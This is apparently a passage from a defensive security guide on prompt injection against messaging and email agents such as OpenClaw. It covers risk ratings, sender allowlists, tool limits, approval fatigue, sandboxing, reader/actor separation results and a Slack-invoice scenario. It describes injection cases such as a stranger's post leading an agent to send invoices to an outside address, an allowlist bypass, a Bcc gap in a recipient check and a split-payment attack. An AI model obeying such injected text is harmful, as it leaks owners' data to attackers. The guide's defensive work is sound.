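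It is worth rerunning each successful attack about ten times, since Dziemian and colleagues found that many didn't work reliably even on the model they had originally beaten. The reliable ones are worth keeping and running again after every change to the model, wrapper or detector. Once the developer has adjusted the defence to stop them, only new attacks can show whether the adjustment stops anything else. Public contests are one source of new attackers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan now repeats its contest regularly and has a three-week bounty programme for indirect injections against complete agent products, which are closer to a deployed messaging agent than a model tested by itself.

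## Deciding what may rest on detection and markers

A developer who has tested a detector and a marker still has to decide what the agent may do if both fail. OpenClaw's threat model is a useful starting point because it rates the risk that remains with each defence in place.

### How OpenClaw rates the remaining risk

The single-page version of OpenClaw's threat model has these ratings:

| Threat | Remaining risk | OpenClaw's reason |
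|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Critical | "Detection only, no blocking", and sophisticated attacks get past |
| Indirect injection | High | The model may ignore the wrapper's instructions |
| Escape from the wrapper | Medium | People regularly discover new escapes |

Since the scanner never blocks a direct injection, only the model's own resistance can keep an accepted sender from misusing the tools. OpenClaw's risk matrix rates indirect injection as equally likely as direct injection but lower in impact. OpenClaw doesn't explain the difference, and an agent that follows instructions in a web page can do as much damage as one that follows instructions in a message. For an assistant that only its owner can message, indirect injection is probably the greater risk.

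An attacker often doesn't need to escape the markers, because a model may follow an instruction inside intact ones. This helps explain the medium rating for escapes, which otherwise seems low if people keep finding new ones.

These grades are judgements, and OpenClaw doesn't apply them consistently. In its matrix, credential theft by a malicious skill and unauthorised command execution both have medium likelihood and critical impact, but OpenClaw rates the theft critical overall and the command execution high.

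OpenClaw has since reworded its page on execution threats. It now describes the remaining risk from direct and indirect injection as dependent on the model, and the wrapper as "soft guidance" that an adaptive attacker can erode. Its risk matrix, on a separate page, still lists direct injection as critical and indirect injection as high. The new wording fits the evidence better. The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem* reports a developer's security test in which OpenClaw scored 2 points out of 100 with common models and 39 with Claude Opus 4.5. But an owner who hasn't tested their own model would be safer planning around the old ratings.

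Huang's *OpenClaw Threat Model* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance article, also rates injection through messaging channels as critical. This agreement adds little evidence, since both ratings are expert judgements about the same software and neither includes a measured attack rate. Huang suggests defending against injected messages by cleaning the input, switching models after signs of abuse and summarising old conversation, all of which act on the text or the model. He lists tool allowlists, sandboxing and approval under a separate threat, the misuse of tools through injection, which he also rates as critical.

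### Lowering the odds and limiting the damage

Detection and markers may make attacks succeed less often, but limits in code must restrict what a successful attack can do. Unlike a marker, a program that checks an email address against a list is guaranteed to work the same way however persuasive the injected text is.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that an agent's boundaries have to hold "even under malicious instruction". The paper proposes a design framework and reports no experiments. A designer can apply this principle by assuming that the detector has raised no alarm and that the model does whatever the attacker wants, then listing the worst thing the agent could do with each tool and with several tools together.

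OpenClaw recommends hard enforcement for anything "whose blast radius you would not accept on a bad day". The blast radius is how much damage one failure can cause. An owner might accept a misleading summary of a Slack channel but not an email that sends every invoice to a stranger.

### Five limits and how they fail

#### Sender allowlists

An allowlist stops strangers from giving the agent tasks directly, but only if the gateway identifies people correctly. OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026) describes an OpenClaw allowlist for commands that also accepted a conversation's identifier, so an owner who had listed a Discord channel or WhatsApp group could authorise its participants. Attackers can also bypass the list through the spoofing faults described earlier, and CraftedSignal and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55376* report cases on Slack and Matrix.

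According to OpenClaw's *Initial access*, the gateway now grades identifiers as verified, asserted, unverified or mutable. It grades both the list entry and the sender, uses the weaker grade, and by default requires at least "asserted". This excludes names that users can change but doesn't require verification, and OpenClaw still rates the spoofing risk as medium. Even a perfect check of the sender doesn't cover text that an approved colleague forwards.

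#### Tool restrictions

An agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. *Prevent prompt injection in email agents*, a guide from Nylas, which sells email interfaces to developers, recommends withholding the send tool from an agent that sorts and drafts mail. A draft waits in the mailbox until a person sends it. If the agent must send, the guide recommends code that checks every recipient against a list and caps emails per hour.

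Such code is easy to get wrong. Nylas advises checking the To, Cc and Bcc recipients, but its sample program checks only the To recipients, so an injected instruction to Bcc a stranger would get past it.

Restricting one tool can also leave data another way out. OpenClaw rates the risk of data theft through its web-fetching tool as high because the agent may still contact any external address and can put private data in the address. Limiting email to approved recipients doesn't ensure that the content is safe either. Nylas acknowledges that an attacker may still trick the model into writing a hostile message to an approved recipient.

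#### Approval of risky actions

OpenClaw recommends explicit confirmation before the agent writes to a new recipient. The weakness of this safeguard is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of a coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic alternative to permission prompts. An owner asked to approve emailing invoices might read the request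 more carefully.

Fatigue also appears outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. In 31, the prompts were uninformative, for example showing a command but not its effect on the files.

Asking for approval less often helps only if the agent still asks before dangerous actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an attack that split a payment into small pieces. The attack always succeeded when the policy allowed each piece without asking, but never once the policy also limited the total. An email agent needs a similar limit, or an attacker could have it send many invoices, one at a time.

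Anthropic's automatic alternative blocked 89 per cent of the commands in its experiment, far more than the testers did. But it uses a classifier to judge each action, so it is also a heuristic detector and still needs firm limits around it.

#### Sandboxing

A sandbox keeps a harmful script away from the owner's files and can also reduce approval fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut approval prompts by 84 per cent.

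A sandbox's benefit depends on its configuration. If an OpenClaw owner leaves the sandbox off and the command location on automatic, commands run on the gateway's computer. If the owner selects the sandbox as the location instead, commands fail when no sandbox is available, which is safer. Huang also warns against giving a container access to Docker's control socket, because the container could then take over the host.

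An attacker may try to change these settings instead of breaking out of the sandbox. MITRE (2026) lists changing an agent's configuration among the common techniques in its OpenClaw investigations. A sandbox for commands also doesn't restrict a mail tool that runs outside it.

#### A reader agent without dangerous tools

In this design, a reader agent processes the untrusted text and passes a summary to an acting agent that has the dangerous tools. *Twin Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern of 2023. OpenClaw recommends a dedicated reader for untrusted mail.

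The handover is the weak point because any OpenClaw agent can message any other by default, so an owner has to restrict which agents the reader can contact. OpenClaw's Gmail integration gives each email a separate session, but the agent keeps its tools and its access to the workspace.

The reader's answer can be false even with a strict handover. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that separating the reader from the acting agent stops injected tool calls but not injected content in the values the acting agent uses. If the acting agent asks for the accountant's address and the reader returns the attacker's, the email goes to the attacker even though it was planned correctly.

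### Testing a reader and an actor in OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much this separation helps by replaying attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest. After removing duplicates, they had 22,899 attacks that had succeeded in the contest's first phase. A single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 Mini followed 649 of these (2.83 per cent), and they used those 649 to compare defences.

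The reader could only store a summary. The actor could retrieve that summary, send email and store a result, but it never received the original message. In the full design, the reader wrote the summary in JSON, a structured text format, with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and action items.

| Design | Successful attacks, of 649 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% |
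| Reader and actor | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor, JSON summary | 0 | 0% |

The paper's 323-fold improvement from isolation is 100 per cent divided by 0.31 per cent. But the baseline is 100 per cent because Cheng and Tsao selected only attacks that had already succeeded against the single agent. Some of these may have succeeded by luck and would have failed on a second run even without a defence. This could explain part of the improvement in every row, but hardly a fall from 649 successful attacks to 2. The difference between 2 and 0 is too small to show that JSON helps once the agents are separate.

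The separation guaranteed that the reader couldn't send anything, whatever instructions an email contained, because it had no mail tool. The actor had one, and in the two successful attacks it sent the attacker's message after reading the reader's summary.

In the full design, injected content still reached 63.7 per cent of the summaries (about 413 of 649). A validator searched the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and stock injection phrases, but it only recorded matches and did not block them, so the actor received summaries that contained parts of an attack. It resisted many of them, which Cheng and Tsao attribute to the summaries having lost the persuasive wording around the instruction.

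Nobody in this study tried to defeat the new design. The contest's participants had written their emails for assistants that read them directly, so they had no reason to make them persuasive after being summarized. Revised attacks have beaten other defences that did well on fixed sets, so the result of zero may not hold against attacks written for this design. The study also used only one model and didn't report how many ordinary tasks the separated agents completed. It is good evidence for separating the tools, but it doesn't justify giving the actor an unrestricted mail tool.

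### A Slack assistant that can send mail

Suppose a small company has an assistant that summarises a public Slack channel and can send email with attachments. A stranger posts a polite request to send the latest invoices to the company's new accountant, at an outside address. The owner then asks the assistant to summarise the channel and deal with anything urgent.

If one agent does everything, the outcome depends on guesses by the detector and the model. The detector finds no trigger phrase in the post. The markers identify the post as outside text, but the owner's request to deal with urgent matters could seem to cover it. If the model decides that it does, the agent sends the invoices outside the company.

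A safer version uses the limits together:

1. A reader agent receives the posts inside boundary markers. Its only tool stores a summary and any requested actions. The program itself adds each author's Slack ID and a link to the post, so that the reader can't falsify them.
2. An acting agent receives the owner's request and the reader's summary. It can look up invoices and write drafts, but it can't send mail, open web pages, run commands or change settings.
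3. Ordinary code checks all of a draft's recipients, including copies and blind copies. It sends mail to the owner's address immediately. It also sends mail without attachments to a short list of colleagues, up to ten emails an hour. Any other draft waits for approval.
4. The code builds the approval request from the draft itself. The request displays the full addresses, a warning about any new one, the attachments and the complete text. It omits the agent's explanation of why the email is necessary, since an attacker may have influenced that.

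The stranger may still get the acting agent to write the draft. The code then detects an unfamiliar address and several attachments, and prompts the owner for approval. A hurried owner could approve the email, but the prompt is about that specific email, and prompts are now rare instead of coming dozens of times a day.

A developer can test steps 3 and 4 without a model by writing a script that submits the drafts an attacker would want. This is more reliable than waiting for a model to misbehave, and the code should give the same result every time.

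Some risk remains. The acting agent could email a colleague in finance to say that a supplier's bank details have changed. The code would send the email because the colleague is on the list and there is no attachment. Huang recommends verifying critical actions through a separate channel, which here would mean phoning the supplier before paying.

#### Why an unflagged message must not unlock the mail tool

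A clean scan is a weak reason to relax these limits. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the detector missed only one attack, but if a clean scan allowed the agent to send mail, the agent could do so while handling that attack.

But the attackers in that example ignore the detector. If passing it unlocks the mail tool, a stranger with a copy of the detector can get access to the tool by rewording a message until it passes. The invoice request would pass without rewording. The lack of an alarm is evidence about a message's wording and gives its author no authority.

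The detector should therefore be able to take tools away but never to add any:

available tools = tools the owner has allowed for the task − tools removed by an alarm

When a scan doesn't flag a message, the agent gains no new permissions. If the owner hasn't allowed it to send mail without approval, it still needs approval.

### From severity tiers to responses

An alarm can then add caution on top of the fixed limits. The table below is a starting point for the Slack assistant. Its last column assumes that the detector misses the attack but the four steps above are in place.

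| Tier and example | Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: an unusual number of links | Log the post | A log entry that someone may have to read | No record of a possible early test by an attacker |
| Medium: a long encoded string | Remove the drafting and invoice tools for this turn | The owner has to repeat a legitimate request | An unwanted draft, which may go to a listed colleague |
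| High: a phrase that overrides earlier instructions | Ask the user before either agent reads the post | An interruption, and more approval fatigue | A false summary, or a harmful draft that waits for approval |
| Critical: a forged control token | Quarantine the post for a reviewer | An urgent post may go unread | The reader may treat a stranger's text as the owner's and corrupt the whole summary |

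Without the fixed limits, every entry in the last column could be an email full of invoices. A miss at the low tier would then do as much damage as one at the critical tier, because the damage depends on the available tools and the tier describes only the text.

Removing tools for a single turn works only if the program also removes the post from the session before the next turn. Otherwise the model may follow the post once the tools are back. If the post stays in the history, the program should keep the restriction until the owner starts a new session.

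The developer also has to limit how often the assistant asks. In the example of 10,000 messages, asking about every alarm would mean about 109 questions, nearly all about harmless posts. The stricter threshold would mean only 15 questions but would miss half of the attacks.

Actions need a separate rule because an unflagged post can still lead to a dangerous action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. It classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. For the Slack assistant, changing an allowlist would be forbidden, saving a draft would be allowed, and sending a file to a new address would need a person's approval.

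### Whether detection and markers are worth keeping

One reason to keep heuristic detection and boundary markers is that they add little overhead. A marker adds a little text to the prompt, and a pattern scan needs no extra model call. If they stop crude attacks, fewer bad drafts reach the owner, who may then read the remaining approval requests more carefully. The detector's log can also help to trace an incident to the post that caused it, or to find out that someone has been testing the agent.

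Detection and markers also help with harms that code can't easily limit. For instance, a recipient check can't prevent a stranger's post from distorting a summary. The only protection is for the model to treat the post as content to report on, which a marker may make more likely.

The case against relying on detection and markers is that good results can create false assurance. Хакер's *OpenClaw уязвим перед фишинговыми атаками и может разглашать данные* (2026) reports that the OpenClaw agent that gave away credentials in the Varonis test also recognised a fake login application and a fraudulent gift-card email. An owner who had seen only these two successes might have trusted the agent with more tools.

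A whole system can also perform well when one of its layers adds little. Anthropic commissioned a test of its automatic action check combined with injection screening, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But without these safeguards, the average attack success rate against its latest models was only 0.09 per cent. The models provided nearly all the protection, so an owner who added the same safeguards to a weaker model couldn't expect the same result.

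Alarm fatigue affects reviewers as well as users. When most alarms are false, a reviewer may soon stop looking closely. A developer can check for this by occasionally adding a harmless test attack to the review queue and recording whether the reviewer notices it. If the reviewer usually misses these tests, the developer should remove the rules that cause the most false alarms before adding new ones.
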